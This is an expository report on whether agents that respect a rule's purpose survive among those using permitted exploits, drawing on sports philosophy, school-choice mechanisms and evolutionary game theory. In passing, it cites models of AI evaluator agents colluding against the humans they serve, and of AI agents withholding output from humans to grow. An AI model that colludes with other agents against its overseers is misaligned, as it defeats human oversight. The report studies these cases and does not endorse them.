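# Whether agents that keep to the spirit of the rules can survive among agents that use every permitted exploit

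## Permitted exploits and the two kinds of agent

People, firms and computer programs often act under shared rules, which seldom cover every case. Sooner or later someone finds a move that the rules allow but that defeats what the rule-writers wanted. Some agents use the move, while others see it and leave it alone. Economists, philosophers of sport and computer scientists have studied what happens to those who leave it alone, including whether competition eventually removes them.

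A *shared mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the actions or programs that several agents submit into an outcome for all of them. An auction is one, and so is a system that assigns children to schools using their parents' ranked lists. The mechanism's *designer* writes the rules and can change them. A *permitted exploit* is a move that the rules allow but that defeats the designer's purpose in writing them. A *spirit-respecting agent* refrains from permitted exploits, while a *literalist agent* uses any move the rules allow whenever it benefits from doing so. An agent may be a person, a firm, or software acting for an owner.

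Suppose a council wants to keep the free parking bays outside some shops for customers, so it limits each car to two hours in a bay. One shopkeeper moves her car to the next bay every two hours. She obeys the rule as written but still takes up a customer's space all day. Her neighbour could do the same but parks ten minutes away and walks. The shopkeeper is a literalist, and her neighbour is a spirit-respecting agent.

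### Exploits, hard play and cheating

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007) uses sport as a model for market morality and distinguishes exploiting the rules from cheating. A cheat breaks a rule and hopes not to be caught, while someone who "games" the rules does something they don't technically prohibit but that nobody meant to permit. Heath says this happens either because the rule-writers never imagined the move or because they couldn't enforce a ban. For example, some athletes without asthma take asthma drugs before a race to improve their breathing, and officials have no real way to tell them from athletes who need the medicine. His business examples include food labelled "now fat free" that never contained fat, and traders at the energy company Enron who gamed California's electricity market. Enron's own legal review found no problem with the practice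 "other than a public-relations risk".

A deliberate foul differs from a permitted exploit because it breaks a rule. A basketball player who fouls an opponent to stop a fast break does so openly and accepts the penalty.

Heath distinguishes exploits from ordinary hard play by the effects of the competition they set off. Tough bargaining and aggressive pricing hurt rivals, but he counts both as fair. Harm to rivals can't be the test, because nearly every competitive move harms a rival, and neither can motive, because everyone wants to win. He compares training with steroids. If one runner starts to train three hours a day, the others have to follow, and once all of them train equally, the most talented runner wins just as before, though they have all given up more of their time. Steroids force runners to keep up in the same way. But training gives spectators better running and usually leaves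 the athletes healthier, whereas the drugs do lasting damage. Whether a move counts as an exploit therefore depends on what the contest is for, and people can disagree about that.

### Whether a permitted exploit is wrong

Many competitors see nothing wrong with using permitted exploits. In *How Far Should You Go to Win?*, the game designer David Sirlin argues that players should use whatever legal move gives them the best chance of winning, and that anyone who dislikes the move should complain to the tournament's governing body. His main reason is that players cannot know what a designer intended. In the online game World of Warcraft, he writes, a player who stepped out of a monster's line of sight so that friends could kill it more easily risked suspension, but a player who waded into a lake where the monster could not follow was considered to be playing well. The game's purpose gave no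 basis for treating the two differently. Sirlin limits his claim to competitive games with short, clear rulebooks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes a more systematic version of the quarrel among philosophers of sport. Formalists hold that a sport consists only of its written rules. They condemn rule-breaking severely, but their critics object that formalism offers no way to judge a move the rules don't address. Broad internalists reply that the rules rest on principles, such as the pursuit of athletic excellence, without which they would make no sense.

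In an 1887 baseball game, Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate, and so was no longer a base runner, when he got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher while a team-mate ran home. The rules forbade interference only by base runners, but the umpire still called the team-mate out. The philosopher John Russell argued that if the umpire had let the play stand, every team would have copied it and the game would have become a wrestling match. Nobody overturned the ruling, and the rule was later changed.

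The case shows that an umpire cannot rule well without some idea of what baseball is for, but broad internalists need to prove more than that. Sirlin could accept the point and still say that Mack did nothing wrong, because he found a gap and the officials closed it. An argument that binds the player has to start from gaps that officials cannot close, as Heath's does. He writes that the law is a blunt instrument, and that some misleading or harmful practices stay legal only because a ban would cost too much or be too clumsy. In those cases, complaining to the governing body achieves nothing, and only the competitors' own restraint keeps the contest useful. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on how quickly and easily the designer can fix the rules. A tournament organiser can ban a move before the next event, but an athletics federation cannot very well ban asthma medicine that some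 athletes need.

The other objection, that purposes are too vague to guide anyone, is harder to dismiss, and experiments lend it some support. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that both the text and the purpose of a rule affect whether people think someone has broken it, but that the text counts for more, especially when people reason analytically. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found the same preference for the text in a cross-cultural survey. They also ran a game in which giving pairs of players a reason to agree on an interpretation, without letting them communicate, made them keep closer to the literal meaning. Their explanation is that people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree on what it says. Their studies had 5,794 participants in total.

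These participants judged whether a rule had been violated. A permitted exploit violates no rule by definition, so a person can side with the text in every such experiment and still think badly of the shopkeeper who keeps moving the car. The findings suggest a practical difficulty more than a moral one, because two agents who both mean to honour the purpose of a rule may have different purposes in mind. Conventionalists, who hold that a sport's norms lie partly in its unwritten customs, have a partial remedy. Footballers, for example, know that they are expected to kick the ball out of play when an opponent lies injured. But a custom may be bad, and critics complain that conventionalism provides no grounds for judging it so.

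Even those who think exploits are wrong tend to be lenient towards agents who use them under competitive pressure. Heath argues that a rival's misconduct may excuse joining in, because refraining can mean losing, but never justifies it. *Strategic Fouls* (2017) similarly defends deliberate fouls as often excusable even if unjustified. Heath also admits that competition would probably prevent any corporation from following all of his principles in the near term. One can examine this claim about survival without first settling the moral question.

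### The payoffs

Suppose two agents meet, and each either uses an exploit or refrains from it. The table shows the payoff to the agent named on the left.

| | The other refrains | The other exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent refrains** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent exploits** | 3 | 0 |

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of situations where each side gains by a choice that leaves both worse off when both make it. In this report, "refrain" and "exploit" mean what formal papers call "cooperate" and "defect".

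Whatever the other agent does, an agent that refrains gives up 1 (it gets 2 instead of 3, or −1 instead of 0) and makes the other better off by 3. When both refrain, each gives up 1 and gains 3, so each ends up with 2. Real exploits vary more than this, and some do little harm to anyone who takes part, but the table shows the case in which restraint helps the other agent and leaves the one that refrains worse off than if it had used the exploit.

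A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. If both agents refrain, either could move from 2 to 3 by exploiting, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. If only one refrains, it could move from −1 to 0 by exploiting. If both exploit, an agent that switched to restraint would fall from 0 to −1. Mutual exploitation is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual restraint.

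### Selection in a population

Nash equilibrium describes agents, or owners, who compare their options. Selection needs no such comparison. Firms that earn more open more branches, and users copy the software that did well for someone else. *Replicator dynamics* is a model of this process in which a type's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ the average payoff of that type against the population as it now stands, and m the average payoff over all types. Then the share changes at the rate

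dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − m)

If a type makes up a tenth of the population and earns 1 more than the average, its share grows at that moment at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation has no term that introduces new types. The equation also leaves out chance, which matters in small populations.

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang derives a similar equation from a model of farms run by AI agents. A fixed number of farms die each period, and the survivors acquire the vacant ones in proportion to what they invested in expansion. His version divides the right-hand side by m, which alters the speed of change but not its direction if m is positive.

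A population is *evolutionarily stable* if it returns to its former composition after a few agents of another type enter. Chassang's formal definition requires a threshold that holds for every possible type of newcomer. Whenever the newcomers' share of the population is below it, replicator dynamics must return each type to its original share. A population is therefore not stable if a newcomer can earn exactly as much as the residents, because that newcomer neither spreads nor dies out.

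### Losing a meeting, shrinking as a type, and being worth replacing

To say that restrained agents "lose" can mean several things, and the answers can differ.

With these payoffs, the restrained agent does worse than the literalist when the two meet, getting −1 to the literalist's 3.

Whether the restrained type shrinks in the population depends on average scores over all meetings. If agents of both types meet their own kind nine times in ten, the restrained ones average 1.7 (nine tenths of 2, less a tenth of 1) and the literalists 0.3. The restrained type then grows, even though it does worse in every encounter with a literalist. The averages are different if agents meet at random.

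According to the table, an owner who replaces a restrained agent with a literalist gains 1 per meeting, as long as the other agents behave as before. But they may notice the swap. If they refrain only towards agents that refrain, the owner's payoff per meeting falls from 2 to 0. This possibility is central to program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts.

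### Who gains from restraint

In the table, the whole benefit of restraint goes to the other participant, but much of what people want from a mechanism goes to third parties. In Heath's account of price competition, two sellers with unsold stock would both earn more if they held their prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and when both do, both earn less. This is the same dilemma as in the table, but here the public wants the sellers to stay caught in it, since buyers get lower prices and everyone learns from those prices what is scarce. Sellers who refrain from undercutting each other have formed a cartel, which antitrust law widely prohibits.

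An agent that "cooperates" in a formal paper therefore does not necessarily respect a mechanism's purpose. Duclaux and colleagues model AI agents whose job is to challenge or evaluate one another on behalf of humans, and in their model mutual cooperation represents collusion against that arrangement. A theorem about how cooperation persists is good news for a mechanism's purpose only when the victims of the exploit are themselves participants.

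Restraint is harder to sustain when the victims are outsiders. The agents in Chassang's farming economy grow barley and hops, trade with one another to brew beer, and then divide the beer between humans and new farms. Sending beer to humans slows their expansion. Chassang contrasts this with earlier work on the evolution of altruism in human societies, where groups that keep their members cooperative do better. Sharing gives his farms no such advantage, because it slows the growth of even a group in which everyone shares. In terms of the table, the restrained agent still gives up its 1, but the 3 goes to someone outside the mechanism, so no participant benefits from having restrained partners.

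Many exploits harm both competitors and the public. The shopkeeper's car takes a parking space from customers, and the neighbouring shops lose those customers, so the other shopkeepers have their own reason to object. A factory that saves money by polluting harms mainly the public, though its lower prices also press cleaner rivals to follow. Heath observes that the petroleum industry fought the ban on leaded petrol, and that American carmakers lobbied against mandatory seat belts and catalytic converters, even though such laws bind all competitors at once. Firms that stood to gain from common restraint would have had little reason to resist, so their resistance suggests that most of the benefit was going to other people.

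## How a permitted exploit takes from those who refrain

When an exploit harms other participants in a mechanism, one can trace what each of them loses. Economists have done this most thoroughly for school assignment, where parents rank schools and a district decides which child goes where. The rules let parents submit any ranking. Some list schools in the order they truly prefer, while others put a less popular school first because they expect a better result.

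### Two ways of assigning school places

Each school has a fixed number of seats and ranks students by priority. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) explains that most Boston schools favoured children with a sibling there and, for half of the seats, children who lived within walking distance. A lottery broke ties.

The *Boston mechanism*, also called immediate acceptance, works in rounds:

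1. Every student applies to the school she ranked first. Each school admits applicants in order of priority until it runs out of seats or applicants. These admissions are final.
2. Every student who still has no place applies to her second choice. Schools with seats left admit these applicants in order of priority, again for good.
3. The rounds continue with third and later choices until every student has a place or has reached the end of her list.

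*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, keeps every admission provisional until the end:

1. Every student applies to her first choice. Each school holds on to the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the rest.
2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on her list. That school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others, even if it had held them since the first round.
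3. When no school rejects anyone, the provisional places become final.

Under the Boston mechanism, a student who ranks a school second comes behind everyone who ranked it first, regardless of her priority there. Under deferred acceptance, her priority counts the same wherever she ranks the school, so she risks nothing by ranking her favourite first. Deferred acceptance is *strategy-proof* for students, meaning no student can do better by misreporting her preferences.

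### A worked example

Schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Student 3 has top priority at X and ranks it first. Students 1 and 2 prefer X, then Y, then Z, and student 1 has priority over student 2 at Y.

If everyone tells the truth under the Boston mechanism, all three students apply to X and student 3 gets it. Students 1 and 2 then apply to Y, where student 1 has priority, so student 2 is assigned to Z. Suppose student 2 instead ranks Y first. She is the only student who applies there in the first round, so she gets the seat permanently. Student 1 loses to student 3 at X, finds Y full, and is assigned to Z.

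The same trick fails under deferred acceptance. School Y holds student 2 in the first round, but student 1 applies there after X rejects her, and Y replaces student 2 with her.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston mechanism, all truthful** | Y | Z | X |
| **Boston mechanism, student 2 ranks Y first** | Z | Y | X |
| **Deferred acceptance, in both cases** | Y | Z | X |

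Student 2 moves up one school by taking the seat at Y that student 1 would otherwise have had, and this transfer is the only harm. Student 1 has priority at Y and would have kept the seat if she had ranked Y first too, so the exploit works only because she refrains. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither student is worse off if both use the exploit, because both end up exactly where honesty would have put them.

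Student 2 broke no rule, but she defeated something the district wanted, because the priority it had given student 1 at Y ended up having no effect. Boston's officials did little to discourage such moves. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues quote the city's school guide, which told parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". It would be unfair to accuse a parent who followed that advice of bad faith.

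Some parents who rank schools honestly may object to gaming the list, while others don't realise that it helps or don't know which schools are popular. The algorithm uses only the lists, so a parent who ranks honestly on principle loses just as much as one who does so out of ignorance.

### Sincere and sophisticated students

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) sets out the standard theory of what happens when both kinds of family use the Boston mechanism. In its model, a *sincere* student always submits her true preferences. A *sophisticated* student submits whichever list serves her best, given what the others submit, so the sophisticated students together play a Nash equilibrium. Each school ranks students in a strict priority order, with no ties.

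Pathak and Sönmez's main result concerns *stable* assignments, in which every student prefers her school to having no place, and no student would rather have a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than hers. They rewrite each school's priority order so that all the sophisticated students come first, together with the sincere students who like that school best. Sincere students for whom it is the second choice come next, then those for whom it is the third, and so on. The original priorities still apply within each group. The equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable assignments under these rewritten priorities. Sincere students therefore lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their favourite.

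This is because a sophisticated student can rank any school first and so compete for it with her full priority. If she wanted a seat held by someone below her in the rewritten order, she could rank that school first and take it, so the assignment would not be an equilibrium. A sincere student can do this only at her true favourite. In the worked example, suppose student 1 is sincere and student 2 is sophisticated. Y is only student 1's second choice, so the rewritten order at Y puts student 2 ahead, and the one stable assignment gives Y to student 2.

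Some sincere students also gain from the Boston mechanism. If student 2 had liked Y best, she would have ranked it first and taken it from student 1 without any strategy. Pathak and Sönmez note that sincere students can win seats this way, but only from other sincere students.

The Boston mechanism may have several equilibria. A sincere student gets the same school in all of them, but a sophisticated student may not. One equilibrium is *Pareto-dominant*, meaning that every student likes her school there at least as much as the one she gets in any other equilibrium. Pathak and Sönmez prove that, in this equilibrium, every sophisticated student gets either the same school as under deferred acceptance or one she likes better.

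The result doesn't extend to every equilibrium. Suppose two sophisticated students each have priority at the school that the other likes best. Each may play safe by putting the school where she has priority at the top of her list. Neither can then gain by changing her list alone, although deferred acceptance would have given both their favourites. In simulations on Boston's data, Pathak and Sönmez randomly chose between 20% and 80% of students to be sincere. In entering classes of more than 2,800, the choice of equilibrium changed the school of fewer than one student on average.

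If every student were sophisticated, no one would lose from a switch to deferred acceptance. Pathak and Sönmez use their result to explain why some Boston parents still opposed the switch. The West Zone Parents Group had about 180 members who met regularly to discuss how to fill in the form. When the city proposed replacing the mechanism in 2005, the group's leader told a public hearing, "Don't change the algorithm", and asked for more resources to help parents make informed choices. But in the theory, sophisticated families have little reason to want those resources spread widely, because when a sincere student becomes sophisticated, she does at least as well as before, and every other sophisticated student does no better and possibly worse.

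This conflict of interest depends partly on there being only one district. *Multi-District School Choice* (Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang, 2026) models two districts and lets some students choose which one to apply in. A sincere student who would get nothing in one district, because she would waste her first choice there, may apply in the other and take a seat that a sophisticated student wanted. If she learned to strategise, she could win a place in the district she prefers and leave that seat free. In large random markets where at least one district uses the Boston mechanism, a constant share of sophisticated students would benefit if some sincere student became sophisticated. A sophisticated student may also prefer deferred acceptance in her own district, though Gonczarowski and colleagues say such cases may be rare.

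### When a lottery breaks the ties

With strict priorities, the submitted lists determine the outcome. But most districts sort students into a few broad priority classes and use a lottery to break ties within each. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) shows that honesty can be an advantage when lotteries break ties. It considers the extreme case in which all students have equal priority at every school, so only the lottery separates them.

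In their simplest example, three students compete for two schools with one seat each. All of them value the better school at 3, the other at 2, and having no place at 0. If all three are sophisticated and behave alike, each ranks the better school first with probability 0.8 and gets 5/3 on average. If one student is instead sincere and the others know it, she always ranks the better school first. That makes it less attractive to the other two, who now rank it first with probability only 0.6. Her average rises to 9/5, and theirs falls to 8/5.

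She gains only because the others know about her commitment. If they took her for an ordinary strategist, they would still rank the better school first with probability 0.8, and she would still average 5/3. Her known commitment drives other applicants away from the school she wants, an effect Babaioff and colleagues call *crowding out*. They compare her to a firm that commits to a plan before its rivals choose theirs.

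Strict priorities remove this effect. In the worked example, student 1 could announce that she will rank X first, but student 3 would still apply there, because student 3's priority guarantees the seat. In a lottery, by contrast, every extra applicant lowers everyone's chances, so people avoid a school if they know others will apply.

Sophisticated students can even end up worse off under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. Babaioff and colleagues describe four students competing for two single seats, at schools A and B. All four value A at 4. Two are sincere and would accept only A, while two are sophisticated and would also accept B, which they value at 3. Under the Boston mechanism, both sophisticated students rank B first and average 1.5, which leaves A to the sincere pair, who average 2. Under deferred acceptance, the sophisticated students would average 2.5 and the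 sincere ones 1.

The two strategists in this example face a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. If both honestly ranked A first, each would average 2.5. But either could then switch to B and get 3 for certain, leaving the other with 4/3. So both switch, which benefits the two students who never strategise.

Sincerity also has a drawback, because a sincere student doesn't react when her favourite schools are full. Babaioff and colleagues give another example, in which everyone ranks three schools in the same order and the third is large but barely worth attending. A student whom everyone knows to be sincere does worse there than a sophisticated one. After the best school rejects her, she applies to the second, which is almost certainly full by then, and loses her safe place at the third. The benefit of crowding others out also shrinks as sincerity spreads, since fewer sophisticated students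 are left to scare off. If everyone else is sincere, a student never does worse by becoming sophisticated, and she may do better.

Babaioff and colleagues study whether such cases persist in large markets, using random markets with as many schools as students and one seat per school. Each student wants only two schools, drawn at random. If students like their second choice more than two thirds as much as their first, a fixed share of them would do better as strategists, however large the market, and another fixed share would do better being sincere and known to be so. A companion theorem shows that within each group, sincere and sophisticated, a fixed share does better under the Boston mechanism and a fixed share under deferred acceptance.

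These theorems prove that both outcomes persist, but not that both are common. The proof comparing the mechanisms counts only one pattern of preferences, involving three students and four schools. In a large market, that pattern guarantees only that at least about 13 in every 100,000 students prefer each mechanism, though the true shares could be much larger.

Other families can rarely tell whether a particular student is sincere, but they may know the reputation of a neighbourhood or social group. Babaioff and colleagues extend their result to such groups, provided that no group's members are too likely to be sincere. A group as a whole can benefit from being sincere if the sophisticated players know about it. However, a single family within it would still do better by quietly strategising, because one family's list would hardly change what others believe about the group.

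Real districts fall between the two models. Boston's sibling and walking-distance priorities set the order of some students and a lottery set the order of the rest, so honest families could have both lost priority and crowded others out. Babaioff and colleagues think the loss is usually the stronger effect, because avoiding a popular school is easy but crowding others out requires a reputation for sincerity. They still recommend deferred acceptance in most markets to policymakers who care mainly about fairness.

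### What families do, and who loses

Strategic rankings are hard to detect because researchers see the lists but not the true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore searched Boston's records for a ranking that would be a mistake whatever a family wanted. They call a school *overdemanded* if more students rank it first than it has seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so anyone who ranks it second wastes that choice. The West Zone Parents Group advised its members either to put a less popular school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one.

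Many families evidently understood this. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 students ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. School officials told the researchers that, of course, not every family near the Lyndon ranked it first, since nobody could get in without priority.

Other families made the mistake of listing two overdemanded schools as their top two choices. Of 15,135 students in the 2001–02 school year, 2,910 (19%) did this, and 782 of those (27%) got none of the schools on their lists, compared with 5% to 8% of all students in each entry grade. The mistake was especially common at schools that took children from the whole city. At the Timilty middle school, with 263 seats, 618 students ranked it first and another 536 ranked it second, although those 536 could not get in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that these families had no neighbourhood parents'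 group to advise them.

The harm traceable to this one mistake is smaller, because only 63 of the 782 would have got a place simply by leaving out the second overdemanded school. This is a minimum, since a different first choice would have helped others, but whether those families would have wanted to give up their first choice depends on how they felt about the risk. The records also don't show which families were honest and which tried to play the system and misjudged it.

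Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018), in *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, tried to separate the groups more directly. In Wake County, North Carolina, families could change their rankings online for two weeks, and the website showed how many students had ranked each school first. An honest family needed to log in only once, but a strategic one had reason to return to check these counts, so Dur and colleagues classified students who logged in once as sincere and the rest as sophisticated. The sophisticated students were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get one of the schools they had listed, because they avoided overdemanded schools.

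Some of that advantage is a trade-off, since a family improves its odds by giving up on the most popular schools. Logins are also an imperfect measure of strategic skill, because parents who care more or have more free time may log in more often. Dur and colleagues, in their *Supplemental Appendix*, class 63.4% of students as sophisticated by this measure. Students who visited more than four times had the largest advantage, at 13.9 points over those who visited once, but students who visited exactly four times had hardly any. If logins tracked strategic skill closely, the advantage would probably rise more steadily with the number of visits.

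Laboratory experiments suggest that few people strategise as well as the models assume. In *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, Featherstone and Niederle (2016) had groups of five participants compete for places at three schools, which all five ranked in the order Gold, Silver, Bronze. Gold had two seats and the others had one each. Three "top" students had priority at every school over two "average" ones. An average student's best plan under the Boston mechanism is to rank Silver first and take it before the top student who misses Gold can apply, just as student 2 takes Y in the worked example. Participants did misreport their preferences, but their choices were still far from the best responses after repeated rounds with feedback. When Featherstone and Niederle changed the preferences so that honesty was an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, participants told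 the truth about as often as they did under deferred acceptance. Real families who strategise badly may therefore lose out, as may those who report their preferences honestly.

Estimates from other cities differ, as Babaioff and colleagues report in their review of the field studies. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, sincere and sophisticated families both did better under the Boston mechanism than they would have under deferred acceptance, but sophisticated families gained more. In Amsterdam, students would have done better under deferred acceptance. Only a study of middle schools in one Beijing neighbourhood found that sincere students gained relative to sophisticated ones. All these estimates rely on reconstructing preferences that families may have had reason to hide, so they are less certain than the counts from Boston. A family choosing a school may care only about its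 own result, but in a population where the more successful type multiplies, the gap between the two groups matters more than whether both gained.

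## Whether unconditional restraint survives selection

An agent practises *unconditional restraint* if it refrains from exploits no matter what other agents do. Whether such agents survive when more successful types multiply faster depends on how their average payoff compares with that of the literalists. If agents meet in pairs, the comparison takes only a little algebra.

### The literalist's advantage

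Game theorists label each payoff in the table with a letter. Each agent gets R (reward) when both refrain and P (punishment) when both exploit. When only one exploits, it gets T (temptation) and its victim gets S (sucker). *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual ordering for the Prisoner's Dilemma as T > R > P > S. The payoffs here are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

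Suppose literalists make up a share x of the population and agents meet at random. A restrained agent then averages (1 − x)R + xS, and a literalist averages (1 − x)T + xP. The literalist's advantage is the difference between the two:

(1 − x)(T − R) + x(P − S)

An agent gains T − R by exploiting a partner who refrains, and P − S by exploiting a partner who exploits. Both equal 1 here, so literalists have an advantage of 1 whether they are one in a thousand or nearly everyone. Restrained agents therefore become a smaller share of the population at every stage and eventually disappear.

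Everyone's payoff falls as the literalists spread. The population average is 2(1 − x), which falls from 2 to 0. The literalists' own average is 3(1 − x), so once they exceed a third of the population, even they earn less than the 2 that everyone earned before they arrived. They keep spreading because they still earn 1 more than the restrained agents, and replicator dynamics depends only on that difference.

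With two types, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (literalist's advantage)

When the advantage is 1, the ratio of literalists to restrained agents grows in proportion to eᵗ. For literalists to go from 1% to 50% of the population, this ratio must grow 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, which takes ln 99, or about 4.6, units of time. They reach 99% after another 4.6 units.

A unit here is the time in which a rare type that earns 1 more than the average multiplies by e, or about 2.7. If the advantage were only 0.1, literalists would still climb from 1% to 50%, but it would take 46 units instead of 4.6. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of the equation that moves in whole generations. In that version, with the advantage back at 1, literalists who start at 1% reach 47% after six generations and 72% after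 seven.

How long a unit lasts in practice depends on how successful strategies spread. Imitation can be slow because, as *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* points out, others have to notice the strategies and work out which works better. An exploit that rivals cannot see may therefore spread mainly through the growth of the firms that use it.

### When exploits collide

The result changes if exploiters do each other enough damage. Suppose P falls to −2, so that an exploiter who meets another exploiter does worse than a literalist who meets one. The literalist's advantage becomes (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. Literalists increase while they are fewer than half the population and decline when they are more than half, so the two types settle at equal shares. Restraint survives, but both types then average 0.5, compared with the 2 they would all earn if everyone refrained.

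Biologists call this the hawk-dove game. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares with another dove but backs down from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by C. If C is greater than V, hawks settle at a fraction V/C of the population.

Morales and colleagues give the example of two cars meeting at a junction. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops and 0 if they crash, while a driver who stops gets 0.7 either way. If a share x of drivers always go and the rest always stop, going has an average advantage of 0.3 − x, so the share who always go settles at 30%. Everyone then averages 0.7. If all drivers gave way to the left, they would average 0.85, because one car would always go and the other would always stop.

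The two types can coexist in this way only if P is lower than S. Mutual exploitation can be unpleasant without meeting this condition. With P at −0.5, for example, the advantage is 1 − x/2, which is always positive, so restraint disappears as before. School choice under the Boston mechanism also fails the condition, at least in the worked example, where neither student was worse off when both played the trick.

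The signs of the two gains in the formula determine the outcome:

| Gain against a restrained agent (T − R) | Gain against a literalist (P − S) | Result under random meeting |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Positive | Literalists take over |
| **Positive** | Negative | The two types coexist |
| **Negative** | Positive | Either type can take over, depending on their starting shares |
| **Negative** | Negative | Restraint takes over |

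### When agents meet their own kind

So far, agents have met at random. Suppose instead that with probability r an agent meets one of its own type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. Restrained agents then get R more often and literalists get P more often. The literalist's advantage becomes

r(P − R) + (1 − r) × (advantage under random meeting)

With the standard payoffs, this is −2r + (1 − r), or 1 − 3r. If r is greater than 1/3, the advantage is negative, and a restrained population drives out any literalists who enter. Because the advantage doesn't depend on x, restrained agents can also spread from a small minority. The threshold of 1/3 is what an agent gives up by refraining, 1, divided by what the other agent gains, 3. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who used it to explain why animals help their relatives.

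*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) extends the idea to a much wider class of interactions. In its model, agents inherit preferences rather than fixed behaviour, and they cannot see one another's preferences. An *index of assortativity* measures how strongly agents tend to meet their own type. It is a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus a newcomer's chance of meeting a resident, when newcomers are very rare. In the simple model above, the index is r.

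An agent that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* gives some weight to her own payoff and some to what she would get if her partner acted as she does. If π(a, b) is the payoff from doing a when the partner does b, she maximises

(1 − κ) π(a, b) + κ π(a, a)

Her *degree of morality*, κ, ranges from 0, where she is purely selfish, to 1, where she always does what would be best if both did it. Alger and Weibull prove that, under certain technical conditions, the preferences that resist invasion are those whose degree of morality equals the index of assortativity. Their proof excludes newcomers who behave exactly like the residents, since both would earn the same payoffs. Agents with other preferences can also survive if they behave the same way.

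With the standard payoffs, if homo moralis expects her partner to exploit, she values exploiting at 0 and refraining at −(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 3κ − 1. If she expects her partner to refrain, she values refraining at 2 and exploiting at 3(1 − κ). In both cases she refrains if κ is above 1/3 and exploits if it is below, the same threshold as before.

A small amount of assortment therefore makes no difference in this game. At an index of assortment of 0.2, an agent with a degree of morality of 0.2 exploits just as a selfish agent does. With other payoffs, the change can be gradual. In Alger and Weibull's example, where T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, homo moralis always exploits at degrees of morality up to 1/4, always refrains at 2/3 or above, and sometimes exploits and sometimes refrains in between.

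The degree of assortment depends on the setting. The index is 1/2 for siblings who each take their values from one parent at random. Alger and Weibull also consider business students who later form partnerships, some of whom adopt a new ethic from a teacher. In a class of a hundred where the teacher influences forty and half of all partnerships are between classmates, the index is about 0.2. That would be too low to protect restraint with the standard payoffs, and the teacher would have to influence more than 67 of the hundred.

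Alger and Weibull explain that meetings are random with respect to type only if the people an agent learns its values from are unrelated to the people it deals with. Neighbours who both learn from and trade with one another satisfy Hamilton's rule more easily than strangers do. In a large online market, a seller may copy its software from anyone and then face buyers from anywhere, so there is little reason to expect agents of the same type to meet more often than by chance. Agents can also create assortment by choosing their partners, though agents who turn some partners away no longer treat everyone alike. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents have hidden preferences but visible labels, every stable outcome pairs agents with the same label.

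Assortment helps only if mutual restraint leaves the participants better off than mutual exploitation. If the benefit of restraint goes entirely to outsiders, as in Chassang's farming economy, a restrained agent gets −1 and a literalist gets 0, whomever they meet. The literalist's advantage is therefore 1 at every value of r. If an exploit only moves a fixed prize from one participant to another, mutual restraint and mutual exploitation give the same payoff (R = P). Assortment then reduces the literalist's advantage but doesn't remove it unless the types never meet.

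### Losing every meeting without dying out

The advantage formula compares what literalists and restrained agents earn against the same kind of partner. It does not compare T with S, the payoffs to a literalist and a restrained agent when they meet each other. A type can therefore earn less than its rival whenever the two meet and still replace it, even when agents meet at random.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, study *zero-determinant* strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some of these strategies allow a player to fix the opponent's long-run payoff whatever the opponent does. One averages 2.455 against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, while Pavlov gets only 2. But Pavlov earns 3 against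 itself, while the zero-determinant strategy earns only 2 against itself because it holds every opponent to 2. In Adami and Hintze's replicator equations, Pavlov drives the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting share they tried, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave much the same result.

The same zero-determinant strategy displaces agents that cooperate unconditionally, because it earns more against them than they earn against one another. Pavlov survives because it reacts to what its partner does.

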